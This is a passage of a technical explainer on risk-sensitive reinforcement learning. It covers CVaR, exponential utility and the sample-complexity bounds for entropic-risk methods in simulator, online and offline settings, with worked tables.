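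Averaging relies on a sound belief, however, and with fixed data the belief may be too optimistic about rarely tried actions, because people often avoid actions they know are bad. If untried actions win only a quarter of the time on average, and the agent should have started with counts of 1 for winning and 3 for losing, an action is worth 4.8 after one win. The averaging agent values it at 8 and cannot correct the error without new data. Pessimism offers crude protection against such a prior.

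A belief would also have prevented the point-estimate agent's crashes. With starting counts of 1 for "crash" and 1 for "no crash", eight clean records give a predicted crash rate of 1 in 10, which happens to be the true rate. Three cells then carry a 27% crash risk, and an agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.1 takes the detour. A risk-neutral agent with the same belief takes the direct road, because it has the higher average return even at the true crash rate. Averaging over models therefore corrects the risk estimate, and the utility function or risk measure determines how much of that risk the agent accepts. Löhr and colleagues did not include an averaging agent in their driving test, so the test does not show whether a set of plausible rates does better than a belief.

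### How much data exponential utility needs

With exponential utility, very rare failures can determine the value of an action, and a dataset must be large to contain them. Suppose an action yields a reward of 1 per step for ten steps, but with probability p it fails and yields nothing. At β = −1, its certainty equivalent is −log[(1 − p)e⁻¹⁰ + p].

| Probability of failure | Expected return | Certainty equivalent, β = −1 |
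|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 22,000 | 9.9995 | 9.31 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.99 | 6.86 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.9 | 4.60 |

A failure rate of 1 in 22,000 hardly changes the mean but lowers the certainty equivalent by 0.69. Yet 10,000 records of the action have a nearly two-in-three chance of containing no failures. CVaR needs less data because it is less sensitive to such rare failures. At α = 0.05, the same failure rate lowers it only from 10 to 9.99.

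A short calculation shows how the necessary data grow. Let G be the return without a failure and suppose p is about e<sup>−|β|G</sup>, the level at which failure and success contribute equally to the expected utility. To know the certainty equivalent to within ε, the agent must know p to within about 2|β|ε e<sup>−|β|G</sup>. An estimate from n records has a standard error of about √(p/n), and setting the two equal gives

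$$n \approx \frac{e^{|\beta| G}}{4\,\beta^2 \varepsilon^2}$$

Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, use rare failures of this kind to prove a lower bound on the amount of data any method needs on the hardest problems. For positive β, they make success rare instead, because a risk-seeking agent's value depends on rare good outcomes.

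*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026; first released in 2025) gave the first such bounds for discounted problems. Mortensen and Talebi use the nested criterion and let the agent request samples of any state and action from a simulator. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so no return exceeds 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon. The bounds depend on x = |β|/(1 − γ), the size of the risk parameter multiplied by the range of possible returns. They proved that some problems require an amount of data that grows as e<sup>x</sup>, but their algorithm's upper bound, the amount guaranteed to be enough, grew as e<sup>2x</sup>. At x = 10, e<sup>2x</sup> is about 22,000 times e<sup>x</sup>.

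In 2026 researchers removed this difference, which Essakine and Vernade trace to a loose treatment of estimation error. A calculation that uses only the range of the exponential utility requires about 1/Δ² samples for a precision of Δ. Since Δ has to be about e<sup>−x</sup>, that means about e<sup>2x</sup> samples. But a rare event has a small variance, and accounting for that reduces the number to about e<sup>x</sup>. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, October 2026) achieved the same improvement for the simulator setting, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, November 2026) gave bounds for a fixed dataset.

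| Study | Source of the data | Growth of the upper bound | Growth of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortensen and Talebi | Simulator | e<sup>2x</sup> | e<sup>x</sup> |
| Bahrami and colleagues, October | Simulator | e<sup>x</sup> | e<sup>x</sup>, from Mortensen and Talebi |
| Essakine and Vernade | Episodes the agent plays itself | e<sup>\|β\|G</sup> | e<sup>\|β\|G</sup> |
| Bahrami and colleagues, November | Fixed dataset | e<sup>x</sup> | e<sup>x</sup> |

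G is now the largest total reward that an episode can produce. For a fixed dataset, the lower bound is proportional to

$$\frac{S\,C}{(1-\gamma)\,\beta^2 \varepsilon^2}\,\big(e^{x} + e^{-x} - 2\big)$$

where S is the number of states and C measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. As β approaches zero, this becomes SC/((1 − γ)³ε²), the known requirement for a risk-neutral agent. Dividing one by the other shows how many times as much data the risk parameter demands on the hardest problems:

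| β | Effective horizon 10 | Effective horizon 20 | Effective horizon 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 5.9 |
| −0.2 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 1.2 million |
| −1 | 220 | 1.2 million | about 10<sup>39</sup> |

A mildly risk-averse agent with a short horizon needs hardly any extra data. In the worst case, a strongly risk-averse agent with a long horizon needs more than it is feasible to collect. The same multiples apply to a risk-seeking agent with a positive β of the same size.

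These are worst cases, and the proof applies only when the allowed error ε is very small. With an effective horizon of 10 and β = −1, ε must be below about 0.0035, when returns range up to 10. Many problems are also easier than one would expect from their horizon. For example, a 15-step episode may give a total reward of at most 1, for reaching a goal. At β = −5, Essakine and Vernade's exponential factor is then e⁵, or about 150, whereas a bound based on the number of steps would give e<sup>75</sup>.

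The coverage number C is specific to fixed data. For each state and action that the best policy uses, Bahrami and colleagues divide the share of time it spends there (capped at 1/S) by the share of the records that come from there. C is the largest of these ratios. Gaps in the records of bad actions don't matter, because the best policy doesn't use them. With ten states, the cap is 10%, so an action that the best policy uses a fifth of the time and that makes up 1% of the records gives a ratio of 10. If it makes up only 0.1%, the ratio is 100, and the agent needs ten times as many records. If the records never contain it, no amount of data is enough.

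Their algorithm plans with exponential utility under the recorded frequencies and also subtracts a penalty for every action with few records. It needs both parts, since β deals only with the chance that appears in the estimated model. An unrecorded action gets the maximum penalty, 1/(1 − γ), which wipes out any value it could have. For an action with n records, the penalty is the smaller of that maximum and approximately

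$$\frac{4\sqrt{2}}{|\beta|}\left[\sqrt{\frac{(e^{x}+e^{-x}-2)\,\ell}{n}} + \frac{(e^{x}-1)\,\ell}{n}\right]$$

where ℓ is a logarithm that grows slowly with the size of the problem and the dataset. Take ten states, four actions, a million records, γ = 0.9 and a 5% allowance for error in the estimates. At β = −0.2 the penalty stays at its maximum until an action has about 1,800 records in a given state, and at β = −1 until it has about 630,000. The constants are conservative, and a practical version would use smaller ones, but the dependence on β would remain.

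The upper and lower bounds for fixed data differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) and by a second factor that depends on how often the best policy visits its least-visited state. If the policy spends 0.1% of its time in that state, the second factor is 1,000. If the policy never visits some state, the upper bound gives no guarantee. Bahrami and colleagues leave closing the gap to future work.
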